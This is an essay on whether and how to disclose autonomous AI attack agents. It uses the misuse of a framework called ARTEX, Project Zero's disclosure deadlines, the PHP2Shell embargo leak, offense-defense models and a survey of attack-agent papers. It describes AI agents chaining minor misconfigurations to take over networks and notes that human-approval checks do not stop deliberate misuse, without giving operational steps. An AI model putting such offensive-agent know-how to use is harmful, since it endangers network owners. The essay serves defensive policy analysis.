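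The weaknesses were not new either. The FBI says that AI-enabled attacks typically combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Each mistake might look too small to fix urgently, and a human attacker might find combining them too tedious. In the ConnectWise case, the decisive weakness was an outside application with more power than was safe, a problem already familiar to security staff before AI agents existed. ARTEX made such weaknesses easier to exploit, but the organisations that left them open share the responsibility.

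The best-documented users of ARTEX, Storm-0940 and the group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, are also experienced spies. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Microsoft's view that attackers are adding agents to "existing offensive security workflows", which describes experts who save time and attack more targets.

Officials believe that beginners benefit. Besides the FBI, Italy's national incident response team warned that agents let attackers, "even those with little structure", achieve results that used to depend on skilled operators. RAND's retest, in which an agent needed no expert guidance, makes this plausible. But no ARTEX user in the published cases has been shown to be a novice. The South Korean attacker comes closest, since CrowdStrike thinks that this person wanted money and was not working for a state. The attacker also left prompts and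 session histories on an open server, which looks amateurish. But experienced criminals can be careless too, and this one combined several AI tools and got into more than one financial institution. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike has a possible suspect in China's Guangdong province but could not confirm the link. It is therefore still unknown what the attacker could have done without ARTEX.

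## Vulnerability disclosure and why it does not cover attack agents

When Autumn-27 published ARTEX, there was no accepted procedure for warning anyone first. People who find a single vulnerability have one, which grew out of years of disputes between security researchers and software companies. Developers of attack agents could try to use it, but nearly every step depends on somebody being able to fix the problem.

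### How researchers disclose a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw privately sends the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a fix. The finder then publishes the details. Happe (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, notes that publication earns the finder prestige, which matters because the work is often unpaid.

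Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* covers vendors that don't answer. The initiative, which acquires flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, tries to make contact twice, waits five business days each time, and may then ask an intermediary for help. If nothing works, it can publish fifteen business days after the first attempt.

Researchers had reasons to distrust private reporting. Happe dates the use of full disclosure to the early 2000s, when vendors often delayed publication or threatened to sue the people who found flaws. Publishing a flaw kept the vendor from hiding it and gave customers a reason to demand a fix, but it also gave attackers the details before a fix existed. Happe and colleagues recount that vendors and the centres that coordinate flaw reports therefore preferred private reports and an agreed publication date.

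Coordinated disclosure was originally called "responsible disclosure". That name implied that anyone who published before the vendor had fixed the flaw was irresponsible, even if the vendor had ignored them for a year, so most of the industry now prefers "coordinated". The Zero Day Initiative's policy still uses "responsible".

Coordinated disclosure without a deadline let the vendor decide when a flaw became public. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade before the company set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish a flaw whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a fix.

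Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and that turning it into a working exploit takes a lot of further research. Anyone with the skill to do that research, it argued, could usually have found another way in. The argument was sensible while such skill was scarce, but it gets weaker if an agent can do the research for a beginner.

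### Shorter deadlines

From 2021, Project Zero followed a rule known as 90+30. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing, so that users had time to install it. A vendor that needed slightly longer could get 14 extra days. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, down from 180.

Project Zero replaced its rule on 13 November 2026, mainly because of AI, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. Language models help attackers find the same flaws researchers are reporting. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its fix, so quickly that "zero patch-to-exploitation time is a reasonable, though imperfect, model". If attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its fix is released, the extra 30 days protect nobody and create a false sense of secrecy.

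Under the new rule, which Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls "Full X", the team publishes every flaw a fixed number of days after the report, currently 90 and set to fall in two steps. The table shows what each version means for a flaw the vendor fixes on day 47.

| Rule | In force | Details published | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30 | 2021 to November 2026 | Day 77 | 30 days after |
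| Full 90 | From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Full 60 | From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Full 30 | From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | 17 days before |

For vendors that fix flaws quickly, the first version is actually more lenient than the old rule. The real tightening starts in February 2027.

Project Zero moved gradually because vendors objected to a sudden change. They warned that it would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their procedures. They also feared that their staff would prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones that had no deadline, and that some vendors would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

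Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the flaws the team has reported, gives an idea of how hard the new deadlines will be to meet. By 3 November, vendors had resolved 57 of the flaws reported in 2026. Of these, 36 took 60 days or fewer, and only 19 took 30 days or fewer. FreeType, an open-source project, never needed more than four days, while Samsung's phone division usually needed more than two months. These figures make vendors look faster than they were, because they exclude another 50 flaws that were still open. Six of those were past their deadline, including five in Google's own Android and Pixel products. But vendors were working towards a 90-day limit and might have been quicker with a shorter one.

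Other organisations have not yet followed. Zero Day Initiative still allowed 120 days in September 2026, although it gives vendors as little as 30 to replace a faulty fix for a critical flaw. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, also allows 120 days. The time a vendor has to fix a flaw may therefore soon differ by a factor of four, depending on who reports it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

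Two flaws in PHP tested the procedure. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). A developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and that the security team could not agree on a fix because every option had serious drawbacks. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which funds work on PHP, calls this a structural failure.

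On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw and run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Both were looking because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so the matching reports are weaker evidence than they seem that AI leads different people to the same flaws. The foundation then made the fix its top priority.

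PHP planned to release the fixes on Thursday, 22 October, but word leaked two days earlier. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, a screenshot of an exploit tool and a short video, followed by public confirmation from the security company watchTowr. PHP brought the release forward by a day.

The leak did not even inform defenders well. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the flaws' severity but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated stopgap advice applied to only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois had read mentioned the measure that PHP's own notice put first for the other flaw.

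Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the PHP Foundation's complaint that Chainguard, a software supplier, had broken the embargo, the agreement to keep quiet until the release. Chainguard had shipped fixes early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. ericlbarnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong. Project Zero regards a public change to source code as usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers can study what changed.

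An embargo gets harder to keep as more people join it. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, partly because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks. By October, people at at least four companies knew about these flaws, in addition to PHP's own team.

Attackers moved quickly, but apparently with little success. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes "mass activity" soon after the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports no mass exploitation by 26 October, and the only successful attacks it reports were on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. These accounts are compatible if most of the activity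 was scanning and failed attempts.

Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". Five weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass exploitation doesn't settle that question, because the alarm removed many targets. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Others presumably installed the fixes faster than they would have without the alarm.

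The case also shows the risk of short deadlines. The fixes came out 71 days after Calif's report, even though the team was working through weekends by the end. If Project Zero had reported these flaws instead, its 60-day rule would have made the details public on 10 October, 11 days before any fix existed. The policy allows exceptions when disclosure would probably cause very widespread harm, and flaws in software behind most of the world's websites would surely qualify. Project Zero has granted exceptions only five times in 12 years, and may need to do so more often.

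### More flaws than people can fix

AI has also increased the number of reports. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. On 25 August alone, the team reported 14 flaws in Apple's image-handling software, and Apple had fixed four of them by early November.

Anthropic's models have found many more flaws, partly through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a restricted model. The company lists these flaws in a public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that in November 2026 VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% therefore had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since a ledger can lag behind the maintainers' work, and maintainers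 probably hadn't had time to act on some of the more recent reports.

The backlog also undermines another older argument for deadlines. Project Zero argued that disclosing "a small number of unfixed vulnerabilities" made no real difference to attackers, which was plausible for 95 flaws over more than a decade. If a strict deadline applied to everything in Anthropic's ledger, thousands of unfixed flaws could become public within a few months. Expert attackers might not need these disclosures, but an AI agent could try the flaws one after another for someone who could not have found any of them.

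Maintainers also have to read reports that lead nowhere. Between July and late October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but people still make every decision and work on every fix, so AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them.

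### From a flaw to a capability

Despite these strains, the procedure gives someone who finds a flaw a place to start. Suppose instead that a researcher has built an agent that can take over a typical company network and wants to disclose it the same way.

It is not clear who should receive a disclosure about an attack agent. The agent may have combined an old flaw in one product with a weak password and a careless setting, and different people are responsible for each. In academic work, the network is often artificial. Happe found two papers that gave ongoing disclosure as a reason for withholding their code. One was an early version of Singer and colleagues' work on Incalmo, whose networks were all simulated, and Happe asks who there was to notify. The other team tested its agent on 50 real websites, found one flaw, and could not reach the site's creator.

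Confirming a report about an attack agent also establishes less than confirming a report of a software flaw. A vendor confirms a flaw by reproducing it, but an agent may succeed in three runs out of ten and then do better with a larger budget or a newer model. Whoever checked the report could confirm only that one version of the agent had worked under certain conditions.

No patch would stop an attack agent altogether, because an agent that finds one route closed can look for another. A patch protects the machines that install it only against the flaw it fixes. If a network has six weaknesses and any one would let an intruder in, fixing five still leaves it open. Some weaknesses may not be software flaws, as with the excessive access rights in the ConnectWise case.

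A disclosure deadline has little purpose when there is no fix to wait for. Project Zero chose 90 days as a demanding but achievable time for a vendor to fix a vulnerability, and the threat of publication gave the vendor a reason to do it. Holding back an attack framework for 90 days puts nobody under that pressure. Defenders could use the time to prepare if they knew what was coming, but the owners of millions of networks would not all be ready on the same day. The delay also achieves less if someone else publishes a similar framework in the meantime.

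The details of a fixed flaw become less useful to attackers as people update their software. This can take years, and Arghire notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, but the number of vulnerable machines does fall. An attack framework stays useful, and may improve when its users connect it to a stronger model. A notice about a PHP flaw also concerns only people who run PHP, whereas almost any organisation with a network could be the victim of an attack agent, and most would never read a notice about it.

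Coordinated disclosure has also dealt with flaws that involved many parties and long delays. Spectre and Meltdown were weaknesses in the design of processors from several manufacturers, and Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing them. Willis (2025) describes the common case in which one company has a fix ready but its users must wait for other companies to build it into their products. In these cases, each company still had a product to repair, and so a reason to want the report.

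Happe drew a different conclusion in 2025, arguing that an agent resembles the general-purpose tools that penetration testers have long released openly, so researchers should report any flaws their agents find but may publish the agents themselves. Happe wanted to deal with the added danger by other means, such as having a person approve the agent's actions. Happe and colleagues have since pointed out that this safeguard stops an honest user from doing damage by accident, but a criminal can approve the attack. The 2025 position therefore needs some other protection against deliberate misuse.

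### Who could be told first

A researcher without a vendor to notify can still warn people who are able to reduce the harm.

The makers of language models are an obvious group to warn. If they knew the framework's typical requests, those that run their own models could watch for them, and those that release open weights could at least train the next version to refuse them. This works only if the maker is willing to act and attackers use its models. A warning to the strictest companies would have affected few ARTEX users.

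Security agencies can reach far more potential victims than a researcher can. The FBI's alert about ARTEX came about three months after the first recorded misuse. The agency could have started preparing its advice earlier if it had been notified before publication. But some governments also break into networks, and a report to one of their agencies might equip its hackers before it helped any defender. A researcher could report to an agency that only does defence, if the country has one.

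Companies that make detection tools could probably do the most within a few weeks, because attack agents are so noisy. In ordinary disclosure, Zero Day Initiative may send its customers filters that block attacks on a flaw when it notifies the vendor, well before there is a fix. VulnCheck may also give its customers details early. In the same way, a researcher could let several security companies study an agent's behaviour and update their products to recognise it. Happe likewise recommends that papers on attack agents include guidance on detection where possible. However, paying customers would benefit first, and attackers could modify the agent until the new rules no longer detected it.

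Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, as the PHP case showed, and a leaked framework would do more damage than a leaked rumour. The researcher can limit this risk by sharing less. A model maker needs examples of the requests it would receive, and a detection company can make good use of recordings of the agent's network traffic, so they may not need the working code.

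## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A researcher who has warned model makers and security companies still has to decide what to tell everyone else. Publication reaches defenders that private warnings would miss, but it also reaches attackers. Whether it improves security depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more, and that can differ between a paper and a working tool.

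### The arguments and their replies

Published exploit code helps defenders study an attack and prepare for it, but attackers can run the code as it is. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, a 2026 study, describes a system that turns public exploit code into rules for spotting the same attack in a company's logs. For 33 of the 45 vulnerabilities studied, exploit code was public a median of 22 days before the first detection rule. Quick conversion could therefore gain defenders about three weeks, but attackers had the code during the same period.

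Attackers also need only one way in, whereas defenders have to protect everything. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than comprehensive defence. Defenders are at less of a disadvantage when one company can protect millions of users at once. In *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021), a study for the security company Kenna, organisations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, which often update automatically, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software.

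Supporters of publication often say that attackers will find the method anyway, which is plausible for a foreign intelligence service but much less so for a teenager who can't program. The teenager may still get a tool from someone more capable, but that takes time and contacts, and some would-be attackers will have neither.

Another argument for publication is that outsiders need to check the results. Security companies and AI developers gain from making attacks sound impressive, and readers have to take a paper's results on trust if its code isn't released. But a few competent people can repeat an experiment without everyone having the tool. The harder problem is choosing those people fairly, since a student or an independent researcher could find a mistake that the invited reviewers missed.

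Publication can also push institutions to act. Full disclosure of software flaws embarrassed companies that had ignored private reports. Publishing an attack agent usually doesn't embarrass any single company, though a public demonstration could still persuade a board to pay for better security. The demonstration would probably be just as persuasive if the agent weren't available to download.

The strongest reason for caution is that publication is hard to reverse, as the surviving forks of ARTEX show, whereas a researcher who waits can still publish later. But during the wait, attackers who already have the capability can keep using it on people who don't know about it. Delay therefore makes most sense when few attackers have the capability and defenders will use the time to prepare.

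### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned these arguments into a list of factors that researchers can assess. Their paper followed a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, pointing out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

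To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They leave out the possibility that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use that excuse. They would prefer that each researcher ask which decision the whole field should make.

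Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether attackers could use the knowledge. Some won't notice a scientific paper or understand it, and others will lack the equipment or skills to apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe say publication most helps attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In what they call the "script kiddie" case, finished exploit code extends this zone to people with almost no skill.

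Defenders, too, may already know about the problem and learn nothing new from publication. If they don't know, the benefit of publishing depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread.

Software flaws are good candidates for publication by these standards. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects less. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

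Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, because it exploits ordinary human habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software company can patch. Detection may not solve the problem either. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that after their detector removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect.

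They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a publication they judge harmful to security may still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

### Applying the factors to attack agents

Attack agents mostly exploit computers rather than human habits, so Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism only partly applies to them. Each flaw an agent uses may have an ordinary fix, although the details are less encouraging.

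Some attackers would get similar tools anyway, since several free hacking frameworks are already available. Publishing another of the same quality would add little, but publishing one that is clearly better or easier to use would still help attackers.

Beginners can't misuse most research because they lack the skill to apply it. An attack framework removes much of this protection because it supplies most of the technical skill.

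Publishing an offensive capability may not lead more people to work on a defence. Security companies and government agencies did a lot of work on ARTEX, but much of it was a response to crimes, and a defence that begins after the harm is a weak argument for publishing. The people who fix software are already busy, with thousands of reported flaws still open, so another warning may only change what they work on.

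Organisations can defend themselves by installing updates, limiting what each account may do and setting decoys that catch noisy AI agents. But security staff mostly knew this before anyone published an attack framework, so publication taught them little. Millions of network owners still have to put these defences in place, although cloud providers and detection companies can do some of the work centrally.

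Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts therefore hold for working attack frameworks, but for a different reason from the one they emphasised. Defenders already know most of the remedies but are slow to apply them, so attackers may learn more from a published tool than defenders do. The case for publication is stronger when it reveals something defenders didn't know, such as a pattern of behaviour they can use to detect AI agents.

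### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much defence a publication has to produce to pay for itself. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1,000 attacks a month would succeed if nobody published the tool. Publication adds 300, but it also leads defenders to take measures that stop a share *d* of the total. It breaks even when

*1,300 × (1 − d) = 1,000*

so *d* is 300 ÷ 1,300, or about 23%. If attackers could nearly have done the same things already, publication might add only 50 attacks, and the defenders would need to stop only about 5%.

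| Attacks added per month | Share defenders must stop to break even |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 300 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The share *d* applies to all the attacks, including those that would have happened without the publication. This is why publication can reduce harm. A company that reacts to one framework by fixing its neglected servers is also safer from attacks that use other frameworks. But *d* should include only measures that people take because of the publication. If they would have fixed the servers after a private warning, those fixes don't count toward *d*.

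In the model, all attacks are equally harmful. If the additional 300 attacks come from beginners and each does half the usual damage, they count as 150 ordinary attacks and the break-even share falls to 13%. If each does three times the usual damage, for example because beginners hit hospitals, the share rises to 47%.

It also ignores time. Suppose the 300 additional attacks a month start at once, while the new defences take six months to prepare and then stop 30% of attacks. Victims suffer 1,800 additional attacks before the defences start working. After that, 910 attacks succeed each month instead of 1,000, so it takes another 20 months to make up for the first six, and by then attackers may well have something better.

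Finally, publication can reduce the total number of attacks while increasing attacks on some organisations. Suppose large and small organisations each suffer 500 of the original 1,000 attacks a month, and publication raises this to 650 each. In response, large organisations stop 40%, leaving 390, and small ones stop 10%, leaving 585. The total falls to 975, so publication passes the test, but small organisations suffer 85 more attacks a month. Small organisations with nobody watching their networks are probably the most likely to be harmed by a published attack framework.

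### Attacks after exploit code became public

Nobody has measured *d* for an attack framework. The closest evidence comes from individual vulnerabilities, and it doesn't all point the same way.

Kenna's study is the most unfavourable to publication. For it, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed nearly 60,000 vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2020, using records from almost 500 organisations and a large maker of security devices. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Defenders were also slower when the code came first, taking an average of 63 days to fix the flaws rather than 53, and detection rules tended to arrive more slowly too.

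Kenna also reports that, among flaws attackers were using, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it and affected six times as many organisations. The study's percentages imply that attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code but under 3% of the others.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the code. Exploit writers and attackers both prefer useful flaws in popular software. Someone may also publish an exploit early because attacks have already begun. Cyentia says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only whether early code had sped up repairs or detection. Kenna also sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Even so, the study is decent evidence against the claim that releasing code before a patch makes defenders move faster.

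Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full disclosure with telling the vendor or security companies first, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks spread faster after full disclosure, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. In LSE Business Review, the two researchers infer that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had protected themselves earlier.

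The two studies compare different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mitra and Ransbotham studied how people announced a flaw, while Kenna studied whether and when finished code was available. Information about a flaw helps both sides, since defenders need to know what to fix. Working code adds less to what defenders know and saves attackers more work. Mitra and Ransbotham also warn that poorer or less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm, and that disclosure helps less when defenders are already overburdened, as many are now.

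The newest evidence is more reassuring. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large American organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws under Project Glasswing. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to 26 large firms outside the programme, roughly in line with the rise in flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited within three months did not change significantly. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return, so more known flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks.

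Because exploitation is rare, however, the figures rule out a doubling but not a moderate increase. The comparison also covers only flaws published up to May 2026, before criminals began to use ARTEX. If attackers have lacked skilled people with time to attack, agents that work all night will ease that shortage, and published exploits may become more useful to attackers.

Studies like these also depend on records that distinguish available exploits from actual attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that 40% of the supposed attack records in one collection were really published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. In the uncorrected data, exploit code and attacks would appear very closely linked, because some published code was recorded as attacks.

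### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Tools that combine many exploits or attack functions resemble agents more closely than single exploits do. Metasploit, the free collection of exploits, appeared in 2003. In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for traces of it in four years of recordings from decoy computers around the world. They ran its exploits against their own decoys, noted the traffic patterns, and searched the recordings for similar ones.

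Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found that attacks jumped within a day or two of an exploit's release and almost stopped soon afterwards. They had expected beginners to hear about new exploits by word of mouth, with attacks rising to a peak and then slowly declining. They concluded that organised groups were watching for new exploits and immediately trying them across the internet, probably from computers the groups had already taken over.

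The researchers could hardly have found the slow pattern they expected, because they filtered out unrelated traffic by keeping mostly activity that peaked within five days of a release. This would have excluded beginners who used an exploit months later. The study is good evidence that some attackers used new exploits almost at once, faster than most organisations install updates, but poor evidence that low-skilled attackers didn't use Metasploit.

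Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that imitates an intruder so that companies can test their defences. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* says it dates from 2012 and that criminals downloaded pirated copies, mostly of older versions, from illegal marketplaces. Charging for the tool therefore didn't keep it from criminals. According to Microsoft, attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's health service in 2021, hijacked more than 80% of its IT system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, hackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

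Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, later joined Microsoft and a health-sector security group in trying to stop this. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) reports that they obtained a court order to seize internet domains that criminals used with the tool. Tenable describes a later operation, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, that took hundreds of rogue copies offline. In 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

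This is the best evidence that people can partly undo a release. But it comes from the product's owner and counts copies rather than attacks, so some criminals may have switched to other tools. The effort also began more than a decade after the tool appeared. Fortra could act against pirates because it owned the software and hadn't allowed them to use it. The developer of a free framework usually has no such claim, although police can still pursue servers that criminals run.

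Both tools also have large benefits that nobody has measured. Professional testers have used them for years to find weaknesses before criminals do, but no database records the intrusions this has prevented. The harm from a published tool is much easier to count than the good it does, and a fair judgement has to allow for that.

### When the most optimistic researcher decides

The argument so far has assumed a single researcher, but several teams may be able to build the same tool, and it becomes public if any one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well.

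Suppose publication would do more harm than good. Each team estimates its value and makes some error, and any team whose estimate comes out positive will publish. If each of *N* teams has a chance *p* of making this mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value of release is negative by about the size of a typical error in a team's estimate, so each team has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance of a harmful release is about 50% with four teams and 82% with ten. It rises even though no individual team is biased, because the most optimistic team determines whether the release happens.

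One historical example is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the design and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become more reluctant to act alone. They can talk to others who have the same knowledge, though this is awkward if the knowledge itself is dangerous. They can also treat the others' silence as evidence. If a team and several others could have published a tool at any time in the past year but didn't, the team should consider what the others saw that it missed. In one version of the model, a lone team should publish whenever it estimates that the net benefit is above zero, but if there are four teams, each should publish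 only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error.

The model assumes that teams make independent errors, but researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences make similar mistakes, so ten teams may behave more like three or four, and their agreement would be less reassuring. It also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but publication brings prestige and customers, which probably makes releases even more likely.

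By contrast, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that society already discourages people from acting alone and has gained a great deal from those who did. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of conformity might not have had good results if people had always followed it, and they discuss the leak of the Pentagon Papers as a case where acting alone did good. Requiring unanimous consent would create the reverse problem by letting the most pessimistic team decide for everyone.

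The essay makes an exception for weapons technology, where it says the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. Attack frameworks are a reason to doubt that such people matter so little. ARTEX's developer said it was for authorised testing and may well have meant it, and several people went on sharing copies after hearing about the attacks. The curse also applies to the people sharing copies, because any one of them can keep the tool available even if all the others remove it.

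### Four levels of publication

Much of the disagreement comes from treating publication as a single choice. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can release anything from a basic insight to an easy-to-use tool, and that different kinds of release help different people. For attack agents, it helps to distinguish four levels of release.

| What the researcher publishes | What defenders gain | What a low-skilled attacker gains |
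|---|---|---|
| The fact that something is possible | A warning | Encouragement, but no ability |
| Measurements, such as success rates and costs | A basis for deciding what to fix and how urgently | Some idea of what is worth trying |
| The general method | Understanding of how the attack works and where to interrupt it | Little without the skill to build it |
| The working tool | Realistic tests and the ability to check every result | Most of the missing skill |

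Revealing that a new kind of attack is possible can help capable attackers a great deal, even without details, because they learn that a line of research will succeed. But AI agents are already known to be able to carry out attacks, so another announcement that one has broken into a practice network helps attackers very little. It is also of little use to defenders unless it includes numbers.

Of the four, measurements have the best balance between helping defenders and helping attackers. A hospital can learn from how long an agent took, how much it cost and which defences stopped it, even if it doesn't have the agent. AISI's results on its 32-step practice network influenced how seriously people took the newest models, but they don't help a beginner break into anything. A skilled attacker can still use measurements to choose the most effective model, and outsiders can't fully check the results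 without the agent.

Publishing the method mainly helps people who can program but couldn't have worked it out themselves. Skilled attackers often could have, and beginners can't use it. Defenders gain more from a method than from numbers if it shows them what an attack depends on. For instance, Singer and colleagues found that models failed mostly at individual commands, which showed both defenders and attackers where the next improvement would come from.

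Publishing a working tool shifts the benefit furthest towards low-skilled attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code makes the most difference to less capable people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. This weakens the common defence that releasing code is harmless because the paper already reveals everything needed, since the paper is enough only for experts, who least need the help.

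Coding agents are narrowing the gap between publishing a method and publishing a tool, because someone who can't program can ask an agent to build what a paper describes. The gap hasn't closed, since newcomers on cybercrime forums were still complaining in 2026 that they got nothing useful this way without expertise. But publishing the method and withholding the tool offers less protection than it did in 2020. Even then, Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to judge a paper by the range of methods likely to develop from it. An agent that works only on a simple practice network may look harmless when it is published, but be much more dangerous after other people fix it and connect it to a better model.

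## Norms for researchers who build attack agents

Researchers mostly decide for themselves how much of an attack agent to publish. In 2025 Happe and Jürgen Cito reviewed 15 experimental agents to see how their makers handled this decision. Thirteen of the papers discussed ethics, and 60% argued that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. Ten teams released the code, prompts and data behind their results. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board, a committee that checks whether research could harm people.

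### How research teams have handled release

In their 2024 papers, Fang and colleagues described agents that exploited software vulnerabilities by themselves, but withheld the detailed steps. Cybench, which tests agents on capture-the-flag challenges, released its code so that others could reproduce the results. Part of the reason for the difference may be that practice challenges are less useful to a criminal than instructions for attacking real software.

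*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives a fuller argument for openness. The researchers wrote that attack agents serve defenders as well as attackers, that another release adds little risk because similar tools exist and are easy to build, that regulators need evidence, and that other scientists must be able to reproduce results. They added that tests by human experts are expensive and that many organisations can't get closed commercial agents. The argument depends mostly on the claim about added risk, but a team can hardly say both that its agent is much better than earlier ones and that releasing it adds little risk. Regulators can also use the results without the code.

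In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) later examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an agent that carries out attacks. They excluded benchmarks. The table gives some of their counts.

| What the paper contained | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment, such as an isolated network | 49 |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 |
| Recognition that attackers could misuse the agent | 31 |
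| Public release of the code or the attack prompts | 27 |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 |
| An explicit weighing of harm against benefit, with a decision | 4 |

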